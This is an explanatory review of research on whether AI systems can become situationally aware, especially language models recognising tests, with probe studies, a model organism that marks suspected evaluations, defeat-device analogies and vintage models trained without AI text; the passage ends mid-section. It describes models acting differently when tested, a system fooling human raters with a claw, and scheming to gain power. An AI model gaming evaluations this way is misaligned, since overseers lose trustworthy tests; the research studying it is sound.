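# Whether situational awareness can emerge in systems trained without human-centered data

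## What is situational awareness, and what counts as data without humans in it?

In AI research, situational awareness means a system's knowledge that it is a trained model and of the situation it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. A system with considerable situational awareness would know that some organisation trained it, roughly how the training worked, and whether its current input comes from training, a test or an ordinary user. Safety researchers worry about this because they learn less from a test if the system can recognise it and adjust its behaviour. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can already tell many tests from ordinary conversations.

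Those models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about AI, and it is unclear how much that matters. A program that trains on chess games, protein sequences or a simulated robot arm gets no text about machine learning. It might still be able to infer that it is being trained from patterns in its inputs, signals inside its own network or the effects of its actions, but it might also be unable to, or gain nothing by doing so. The answer depends heavily on how one defines situational awareness and what one counts as data without humans in it.

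Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the term its current sense in a 2022 essay. *Situational Awareness*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that people also apply the phrase to human decision-makers and their grasp of where AI is heading, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does in his work of the same name. Here the term refers only to an AI system's own awareness.

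### How these systems learn

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve a score. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that developers pick to shape the model's behaviour.

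In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. The reward can come from a fixed rule, such as one that rewards winning a game, or from human judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, trains a second model to imitate people's ratings and then uses its output as the reward. Deployment is the period of use after training.

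A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find out what information they carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

### Three definitions

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines situational awareness as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the model itself and the context in which it runs, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. A model can hold many facts and fail to apply them. The skill comes in degrees. A highly aware model could use knowledge of how its human supervisors will react to its actions. It could also use the fact that it is a machine learning system on physical hardware, and a good guess at the algorithms and data used to train it.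 It would also know which interface it acts through and how people might deploy other copies of it.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set three conditions for situational awareness. The model knows the full development process of models like itself in technical detail; it can recognise which stage of that process it is in; and both pieces of knowledge are self-locating. They explain self-locating knowledge with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a severe illness. He now knows that fact, but he will not look for the pills until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

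*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. It defines a model as situationally aware if it understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the objective world in general.

These differences are mostly matters of emphasis for a language model, but whether a chess program can qualify depends almost entirely on which definition is used. Berglund and colleagues explain in a footnote that they have in mind about as much technical detail as a human machine learning engineer knows. Most people would fail that condition, and on this reading a system trained without text about AI fails more or less by definition. Ngo and colleagues allow for partial cases, but most of their list concerns humans and human engineering. Carlsmith's version requires much less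 of that knowledge, since a system could in principle learn what its training rewards from the rewards themselves. Its last clause is harder to meet, because a narrow system, meaning a model trained on one restricted domain, has little access to the objective world in general.

An appendix to *Taken out of context* formalises the definition. A model M knows a proposition if it outputs "Yes" to every paraphrase of the question whether that proposition is true. To be situationally aware, M must know the facts about how developers build models like it, know whether any given input comes from the training or the test distribution, and act on what it knows, so that if M knows that ŷ is the output with the highest reward for an input x, then M(x) = ŷ. Berglund and colleagues do not claim that this is an especially good formalisation, only that one is possible. It assumes that the model can answer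 yes-or-no questions, which works well enough for a chatbot. Researchers cannot put such questions to a protein model, so they have to rely on behaviour and probes.

None of these definitions requires consciousness. Ngo and colleagues say that behavioural tests can measure situational awareness and that readers should not confuse it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating artificial systems, favours the word "awareness" partly because awareness comes in degrees and researchers can compare it across very different systems without first settling which of them, if any, are conscious. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the systems in his report would matter morally in their own right, but treats this as a separate issue. The vocabulary can still mislead. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025)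 compare current research on AI deception with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read human traits into their animals on the basis of anecdotes. They urge their colleagues to avoid mentalistic language that the evidence does not warrant.

### General and self-locating information

Pitt with his newspaper has plenty of information about the world but lacks one fact about his own place in it. Carlsmith makes the same distinction for AI systems. General information is about the objective world, including how machine learning works. Self-locating information is about the model's own place in that world, such as what sort of model it is, what reward signal it is being trained on, and at which laboratory and in what period.

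Carlsmith adapted the distinction from José Luis Ricón, who argued in a 2023 essay on the blog Nintil that earlier definitions conflated having a model of the world with having self-knowledge, which is much harder. Ricón granted that GPT-4 had a reasonable model of the world, since it could give sensible advice about social situations, but doubted that it had knowledge of itself as an entity that runs on particular servers and may have copies elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues similarly distinguish third-party understanding, which is knowing how people evaluate language models in general, from first-party understanding, which is being able to exploit that knowledge when one is the model under evaluation.

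Text about AI contains a lot of general information but surprisingly little self-locating information, the kind that tells a model about its own situation. In a joking footnote, Carlsmith tells any model currently trying to predict his sentence that it is in training at OpenAI, on a certain server. He then admits that he made up the details and that the model might be in training at Google instead. The same sentence can appear in two training sets and be true of only one of the models, so a model needs some independent evidence about which case it is in to learn anything from the sentence.

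A developer who removes all text about AI mainly removes general information, above all the concept of a trained network. The system's inputs, rewards or activations may still contain evidence about its own position. It is harder to say whether the system could make sense of that evidence without the concept, but it might not need to understand much. Carlsmith notes that a model could in principle conclude that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably achieve its goals better if it performs well according to the training signal.

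### A working scale of four steps

The definitions above all suit systems that can talk, or future systems built on them. For systems that cannot talk, it helps to divide situational awareness into four steps. This scale is a working tool for the comparisons below, and none of the papers above proposes it.

1. Discrimination: the system responds to, or internally encodes, a difference between two conditions, such as test and use. It need not know what the difference means.
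2. Process inference: the system forms a model of the process that produces its inputs or rewards, including any people behind it.
3. Self-location: the system identifies itself as a particular thing within a model of the world, for example as the system that this process is training.
4. Use of the result: the system behaves differently because of where it has located itself.

Situational awareness in the full sense requires all four, but a system can have some without the others. Cotra's original essay, which Nintil quotes at length, gives helpful examples from outside machine learning. The simple program that controls a background character in a video game shows no sign of any of the four. A laboratory mouse plausibly has a somewhat stable sense of self and some idea that humans control its surroundings, but no notion of science or of the experiment it is in. A dog can take into account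 that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, which involves discrimination and some process inference about the owner. The dog has never learned from text, but it has lived among people all its life, which is also a kind of human-centered data.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out another scale, with five levels: a system can identify itself as an AI, then distinguish contexts such as evaluation and deployment, then understand its own training, then reason about what its outputs mean for its future, and finally predict and model its own behaviour. This order makes sense for a chatbot, which learns early to say that it is an AI. For a game-playing agent, the first two levels would probably be reversed, because telling two contexts apart can be easy for such an agent, but it may never identify itself as an AI in any meaningful sense.

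### Two hard cases

Volkswagen's emissions software defeated a test without anything one would call knowledge. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in 2015 over the software, which detected when a vehicle was running on a dynamometer, the test stand laboratories use to measure emissions, and changed the engine's calibration. The cars did well in the laboratory but emitted substantially more on the road. Such devices typically recognize the test stand by its characteristic patterns of steering and timing.

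On the four-step scale, the software had only discrimination. Its behaviour changed in a way that profited the company, but the engineers who wrote the rule did the reasoning about regulators, test procedures and which car was under test. This fits how the scheme was discovered. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the open road, where the cues of the test stand were absent, and the cars kept polluting. An engineer at the wheel who knew about the measuring equipment could have adapted to it.

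Ferrara generalises the case to AI. Take a model M, a stated pass criterion φ, and some measurable property π of the input. M contains a defeat device if three things hold:

- The discriminator: π is more or less common in evaluation than in deployment, P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
- The swap: M's outputs differ systematically with π, and neither M nor its operators declare this.
- The gap: M's average score on φ is higher in evaluation than in deployment, by some amount Δ > 0.

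Ferrara calls a defeat device engineered if an operator put it there and emergent if it arose from training pressure alone. The definition doesn't require intention or understanding, so it can be applied to any kind of system, including chess programs. For the same reason, a defeat device, even an emergent one, is not evidence of process inference or self-location.

The formal conditions may also cover more than Ferrara intends. Suppose an image classifier works badly on dark photographs and its developers happen to test it mostly on bright ones. Brightness differs between test and use, the outputs vary with it, nobody has declared this, and the test score is too high. Ferrara means to exclude such accidents on the ground that no input property conditions the change in behaviour, but brightness seems to be such a property. Narrow systems can easily learn to discriminate between inputs, and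 this can look like a more sophisticated ability. Summerfield and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to his trainer, who unknowingly cued him by breathing out.

The opposite case is a model that recites "I am a language model" because developers trained it to. Cotra (2023) gives the simplest version of this worry in the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, where she notes that anyone can write a one-line program that prints that it is an AI model, with no internal structure behind the claim. Such a program outputs the words that would report self-location but does not distinguish between even two conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the same doubt about published experiments. A model that describes its own behaviour may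 be following a learned response template, and a model that recognises a public benchmark may just have memorised it.

Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training, where earlier tests of other models had been inconclusive. Even a high score leaves doubt, because a model could reach it either by recognizing itself as the system in question or by having learned which answers people expect from a chatbot. It would help to check whether the model also uses what it says about itself in other tasks. Cotra mentions one such check from early 2023, in which models that called themselves AI models were inconsistent when asked to write code that would call the same model through OpenAI's programming interface.

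Carlsmith cautions against too much suspicion. If a model uses the information "I am GPT-4" throughout its interactions as seamlessly as it would with real understanding, the default hypothesis should be that it has something like real understanding. That seems right, but much depends on whether a model meets that condition. Cotra expects no sharp line between memorisation and understanding, and compares this to arithmetic, where small models had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4 and larger ones began to do something closer to calculating.

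### Four kinds of restricted data

Human-centered data is data about people, their writing, their institutions and their machines, especially text about AI. Developers can leave out very different amounts of it, and some researchers propose excluding it as a safety measure. A restriction also has to cover every stage of training, because a model that never saw the word "computer" in pretraining can still learn from fine-tuning that it is an AI. Berglund and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards models for describing themselves accurately.

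The mildest restriction removes text about AI but keeps other human text. Developers can filter by topic, or train a vintage language model, which sees only text from before a chosen date. Nearly everything about people remains. Victorian books don't discuss neural networks, but they describe examinations, inspectors and pupils who behave while the schoolmaster is watching, which is most of what a model would need to form the idea of being tested.

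Such a collection also shows traces of whoever assembled it. Berglund and colleagues list several, in a discussion they call speculative. Compilers leave out particular documents and take each source from a particular span of dates. They also remove duplicates, which leaves a faint pattern. For example, if they drop any document that shares 2,000 consecutive word-pieces with another, then a document that has matched an earlier one for 1,999 must differ at the next. Berglund and colleagues worry that a model might read about such rules and apply them, but the patterns are in the data whether or not anyone has described them. A modern collection is also lopsided, since most of it comes from American websites of the 2020s, a tiny part of the places and times in which people have used language.

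Some human records contain no prose. A database of chess games, for example, contains moves but no sentences. Because people made those moves, a network that predicts them well has to predict human behavior, including fashions in openings, blunders when the clock runs low and the habit of resigning before checkmate. Process inference can therefore uncover two opponents of limited skill who want to win, but the records contain no mention of a machine being trained on them.

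People do not produce the content of measurements of nature. Protein sequences and genomes, for example, are products of evolution. But people still influence the data, because biologists choose to sequence what interests them or causes disease, use instruments that make characteristic errors, and store the results in formats they designed. Photographs are harder to classify, because a camera records nature but a person chose where to point it, often at other people.

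The last kind is experience that a system generates for itself in a simulator. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. People still wrote the rules, chose the reward, decided when an episode ends and left bugs in the code. Ngo and colleagues note that agents sometimes learn to exploit such bugs. Human-like features of the trained system, however, are not necessarily traces of people. AlphaZero came to represent concepts that human players use, such as king safety, most likely because they are useful in chess for humans and programs alike. The network therefore can't learn anything about humans from having such a concept, and researchers can't use it to judge whether the network has inferred that humans exist.

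Training involves people much more directly when the reward comes from human judgement. Ngo and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which human raters trained a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to the raters to be holding the ball. It had read nothing about raters or cameras. The rewards alone had shaped its behaviour around what a person watching through the camera could see. That is a fact about people, but it hardly follows that the system represented it as one.

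## How do language models come to recognise tests?

Unlike the system with the claw, language models were trained on papers about AI testing, copies of the tests and a good deal of online argument about both. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from ordinary use, and most research on it deals with these models. Researchers have much less often measured training awareness, the ability to tell training from deployment.

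### Asking the model outright

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from one. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models of the time. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0; the best model reached 0.83 overall. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores went as high as 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with software tools.

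People were better at recognising tests than the best model. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) puts the human score at about 0.92. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.819, presumably because its 500 transcripts were all chats, where tests seem harder to spot.

EvalDetectBench repeats the exercise with models from 2025 and early 2026. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and each model answers up to five questions about every transcript. Li and colleagues picked the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best within each of the three closed-source families.

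On the four-step scale, a good score shows discrimination and some process inference, since the model correctly judges what kind of process produced the text. It does not show self-location, because another model often wrote the transcript, and a human reader can do the same task without thinking they are an AI.

The questions also supply the concept of a test. One is whether the interaction comes from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or from a production setting. A system without the concept of a benchmark could sort the transcripts into the right two groups but could not label them. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound partly because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

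### What gives a test away

A test can look artificial because of its task or its surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which they carried out at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. They logged the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had a model summarise each job. They then ran the same jobs in a simulation, where another model played the user and produced the output of the software tools.

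When shown a real and a simulated transcript side by side, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best managed 62%. But when the simulated job gave the model an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, all the models tended to pick the simulated transcript as the test. The simulator was the same, so they were probably reacting to the task itself. To find such a task suspicious, a model would need some idea of what companies ordinarily ask AI systems to do, although it may also have learned that certain vocabulary is common in tests.

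OpenAI has gone further and tested a model without artificial prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut off everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Rates of evaluation awareness were close to those in real use and far below those in traditional tests. Every reply was part of a test, but very little in the conversation could have revealed this.

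Language models therefore seem to recognise tests from the contents of their input, and a chess program or a robot controller could have the same kind of evidence.

### Signals inside the network

Probes avoid the need to ask the model anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as real use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). Write a(x) for the activations at the last word-piece of prompt x in a given layer of the network. The average difference between the real-use prompts x⁺ and the test prompts x⁻ gives a direction v, and any new prompt gets a score s according to how far its activations lie along that direction:

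v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)], s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

A high score means that the prompt resembles real use. Heidari and colleagues computed this score for real user conversations and for questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, in six open models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. In every model, the best layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it comes from the best of many layers, and some of the others did worse than chance.

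A second model acting as judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK questions, and the probe's score barely predicted the exceptions. Heidari and colleagues then added the "test" direction to the activations while the models were writing. In three of the four models, talk of being tested increased by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the judge's scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore has some connection to the concept of evaluation, at least in that adding it makes these models talk more about being tested. These results are evidence of discrimination and weak evidence of process inference.

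Their most useful result on the origin of the ability comes from Olmo 3, a family of models with public copies from successive stages of training. The base model, which has only been pretrained, already separated tests from real use. The separation became clearly stronger after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then stayed roughly level through preference training and training for step-by-step reasoning. The direction that separates tests from real use also changed little after supervised fine-tuning. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.998 between the stages from fine-tuning onwards, but between the base model and those stages it was only 0.72 in the smaller Olmo and 0.83 in the larger.

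The models' answers changed in a similar way. After supervised fine-tuning, the share with some sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the smaller model. In the larger model it rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, and the reasoning version reached 6.1%.

The base model must have learned the distinction from the documents it was trained to predict. It may have learned what an evaluation is, or only that exam-like questions tend to appear near words about evaluation. Fine-tuning could then add other influences, such as the habit of answering as an AI assistant or practice on questions that resemble benchmarks, but comparing the checkpoints does not separate their effects.

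A much wider survey also found that fine-tuning played a large part. Nayan and colleagues ran eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. When they asked the models to classify Needham's chat transcripts, 24 of the 37 beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Models with 2 billion weights or fewer stayed near 0.5. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by only about 0.07, while fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17. Letting a model reason before answering brought no reliable gain. Instruction tuning makes models better at answering almost any question, so some of the gain may have little to do with recognising tests. The Olmo probes are better evidence here because they don't depend on the model's answers.

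### Is the probe reading style?

Benchmark questions look different from the messages people send to chatbots. They often have lettered options and a fixed layout, and they lack casual openings like "hey, quick question". A probe that separates the two may be detecting only the layout.

Devbunova tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, by varying the format and the purpose of a prompt independently. She had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For test items that look like conversation, she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The standard probe learned only from ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. A second, "paired" probe learned from all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test. The table shows how often each probe labelled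 a prompt as a test.

| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test item that looks like conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the test template. It labelled almost every user request rewritten in that template as a test and missed every conversational test item. Prompt length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts used to train the probe. Formal language does not explain it either, because the probe labelled almost none of the user requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone but left free-form.

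Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as a sign that the model represents context apart from format, but this may overstate the result. The conversational test items all came from one dataset and the user requests from another, while a single language model wrote all the requests in benchmark format. A probe could get the same scores by learning to recognise each of these sources, without detecting anything common to tests in general.

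EvalDetectBench gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Li and colleagues had six models write transcripts of real use and had the same six judge them. The identity of the writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like a transcript seemed, when it should have accounted for none. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. The main cause was style, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages with a different model did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues did not show that the judges knew which model had written a transcript. The judges also gave similar average scores to transcripts from their own model family (0.498) and from others (0.521), so there is little sign that they recognised themselves.

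The objection also applies to models' own answers. The best open model in the survey by Nayan and colleagues scored only 0.622 on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, and some models that had done well on chat transcripts fell to chance. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, for example, went from 0.676 to 0.508. Models' scores on the chat transcripts and on Devbunova's prompts were not significantly correlated.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless believe that a deeper signal exists. They took questions that ask a model whether its developers are currently overseeing it, and reworded them until Gemma's accuracy fell from 0.575 to 0.338. A probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98 on the new versions, so the information remained in the activations even when the model answered incorrectly. But the reworded questions kept the same subject matter, and the probe could have been detecting that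 instead.

The two prompts in each of Heidari and colleagues' pairs share a style and a topic, so the direction they found is unlikely to represent layout. However, their test of it still compared a benchmark with real conversations, which, as they acknowledge, differ in topic, style and length.

The discrimination is still real. If all tests share a template, a system that responds to the template will behave differently in tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. But the objection means that the result shows only discrimination, not process inference. It also makes the ability look less dependent on human writing about AI, since a system can notice four lettered options without having read about benchmarks.

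### When nobody asks

Models sometimes bring up testing unprompted. In 2024, while searching for a sentence that testers had hidden in a long text, Claude 3 Opus wrote that someone might have put it there to see whether the model was paying attention. Such remarks have since become common enough for developers to count them in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model.

According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. They also cite Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who found that reasoning of this kind emerged in OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning on capabilities alone. Pretraining text about AI may still have supplied the ideas, but it seems developers need not train a model specifically to think about tests. Such remarks can have practical consequences. Heidari and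 colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on an Anthropic model's alignment because the model too often remarked that it was being tested.

A model may mention tests less often even as it recognises more of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes measurements by the UK AI Security Institute from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the model after an interaction whether it had been in an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The rate at which the models spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

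A model that writes "I may be in a test" during a task comes closer to self-location than one that sorts transcripts, because the remark is about its own situation. The remark could still be a learned phrase triggered by test-like prompts. The best check would be whether the model behaves differently as a result, which is the fourth step. The evidence for that is mixed.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and varied a sentence of framing. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If they had behaved better only because they were being graded, they should have complied more often than with the plain requests when told that the situation was real. Both sentences may have made the request sound more serious.

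Experiments that edit a model's reasoning directly have also produced conflicting results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had little or no effect on open models' answers.

All these figures are about tests, so they do not show that a model can tell training from deployment. The inputs alone may often be too similar for a model to do so. Berglund and colleagues note that no model could distinguish two identical stages of development. However, some training methods disturb a network's activations, which would give it evidence that is not in any transcript.

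### From reading about tests to recognising them

A language model can learn about tests during pretraining from papers, code and discussions that describe how developers test AI systems. It stores some of this information in its weights. To use this information when a later test prompt does not mention the documents, the model must connect the prompt with the stored description, recognise that the description applies to itself, and choose its answer accordingly.

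Berglund and colleagues call the central ability out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that do not appear in the prompt. In 2023 they tested it on GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, both now very old. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned the models on descriptions of them, for example that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They asked the models, in English, how Pangolin would reply to a question, and counted the answer as correct if it was in German.

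After training on 300 identical copies of each chatbot description, the largest GPT-3 model acted on the description correctly at most 6% of the time, against 2% without that training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents, one linking the company to Pangolin and one linking Pangolin to German. The best model got 9% right. Even small models could recite a description they had learned, but acting on it was harder, and larger models did so more accurately.

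A further experiment added reinforcement learning. The prompt named Pangolin and asked in English for a film review, and the model earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a model trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached about 9.2. A model trained on the same data without those descriptions never learned to write in German, and its average reward stayed near 0.95. The descriptions led the first model to a strategy that trial and error alone did not reach in the time allowed. Once the reward had reinforced writing in German, the model tended to do so even when the prompt named other chatbots, so it no longer depended on the description.

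This shows that a model can store a description and use it later, but it does not show self-location, because the prompt specified which chatbot the model should be.

Donnelly and colleagues come closer to the full route with a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI. According to the documents, the company's X100 models print a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. A second round of training taught the model to keep the sign but leave out any reasoning about tests.

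When the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) identified it as an X100, the model printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, in 14.8% of real user conversations, and on only 5.0% of requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Adding a statement that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Stating that it was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every benchmark where this was tried. The questions stayed the same, so the model must have tied the sign to the idea of evaluation and not just to the format of the questions.

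The model's evaluation awareness mostly predated the documents, which mainly taught it a rule about when to print a sign. The original Qwen model already remarked that it seemed to be answering a test question on 34.5% of MMLU questions, and across the benchmarks the new model tended to print the sign on the prompts where the original had made such remarks.

The examples in the second round of training came from benchmark answers with the sign and user conversations without it, so that round directly rewarded the model for telling the two apart. The model also printed the sign on 90.8% of MMLU questions when no system prompt called it an X100. That could be self-location, with the model applying what it had learned about X100s to itself, or a habit from the second round.

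Donnelly and colleagues also used the organism to check the probes. They tested whether a direction built in the same way as Heidari and colleagues' direction, from 16 contrasting pairs, could predict when the sign would appear. Its median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.485 just before the model began to reason, no better than guessing. The best of their ten probes reached 0.661. A direction that separates benchmarks from conversations on average may therefore be a poor indicator of whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test.

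Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic version of the text route in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, knowledge about evaluations from training may cause models to behave more safely even if they never mention being evaluated. If that holds up, it would be fairly direct evidence that reading about tests can change how models behave when tested, although a model could have learned the expected answers without recognising that it was being tested.

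### Why these experiments cannot show that the text is necessary

Every model in these experiments was pretrained on text about AI, including the 37 open models, which differ in size and fine-tuning. The earliest Olmo checkpoint that Heidari and colleagues probed comes from the end of pretraining, after the model had been trained on nearly all of its data. Berglund and Donnelly both added documents to models that had already learned what a chatbot was.

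Adding discussion of AI to a model's training data can show that such text is one way to acquire the ability to recognise tests. To find out whether it is the only way, researchers have to train a model on data without any discussion of AI and compare it with an otherwise identical model whose data includes it. They also need a measure that the first model could pass. A model whose training data never mentioned benchmarks or language models will fail if asked whether a transcript comes from a language-model benchmark, even if its activations separate benchmark transcripts from others. A probe could find that separation, but it might reflect only style, because a model with no concept of a test could still tell a multiple-choice question from a conversation.

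## What does a language model know of itself when text about AI is removed?

In 2026, two teams published pairs of models that come close to this comparison. One team trained one model only on English text from before 1931 and the other on the modern web. The second team trained both models on modern text but filtered most discussion of AI out of the data for one. Neither team was mainly interested in self-knowledge, so their results only partly answer the question.

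### A model that stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Levine and colleagues chose this cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. Its modern twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The twin does better on standard tests, but about half of its lead on knowledge questions disappears when Levine and colleagues remove the questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models score similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

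Talkie's training text contains a great deal about people and almost nothing about AI. In 1930 a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. When a user asked talkie about digital computers, it answered that they work with their fingers, whereas other computers use machines. Writers had imagined thinking machines by then. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) discusses whether machines could become conscious, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Both may be in talkie's training text, but no author of the period described a network that learns by predicting text.

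There seems to be no published test of whether a vintage model can work out what it is. Talkie was the largest vintage model its developers knew of in April 2026, and *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the largest. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models of Polish from before 1918 and mentions Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese. Most of these developers want to study historical language or test forecasts without hindsight, and they evaluate their models for those purposes.

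### How talkie describes itself

The evidence so far is anecdotal. ArisC, a LessWrong user, reports that the language model talkie, when asked what it is, claims to be a man with memories of childhood. Another user asked it to describe itself in human terms, which made a human answer likely, and it claimed to be an unmarried writer, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton.

Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that when talkie was released, David Duvenaud, one of its three developers, wrote that it has no system prompt and that, as far as the team could tell, these models were not yet smart enough to work out their cutoff date by introspection. This is a developer's impression, which he did not present as a measurement, and it concerns only the date at which the model's knowledge ends. A model could be unable to work out that date and still know that it was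 a machine.

Models trained on text about AI also tend to speak as humans before fine-tuning, so the absence of such text may not explain why talkie claims to be a man. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small model whose training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. Only 62 contained a speaker who claimed to be an AI, and she judged all 62 to be accidental. The model typically continued as whatever human speaker the prompt suggested, such as someone answering a reporter's questions.

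OLMo 2 comes from a later period, and its pretraining text did include chatbot transcripts. It could write about machines that talk about themselves, but it did not usually write as one. Before fine-tuning, it referred to AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations. Across all of pretraining, Šekrst counted 765 continuations in which the speaker claimed to be an AI, but 74% of them followed prompts that began a story about a chatbot.

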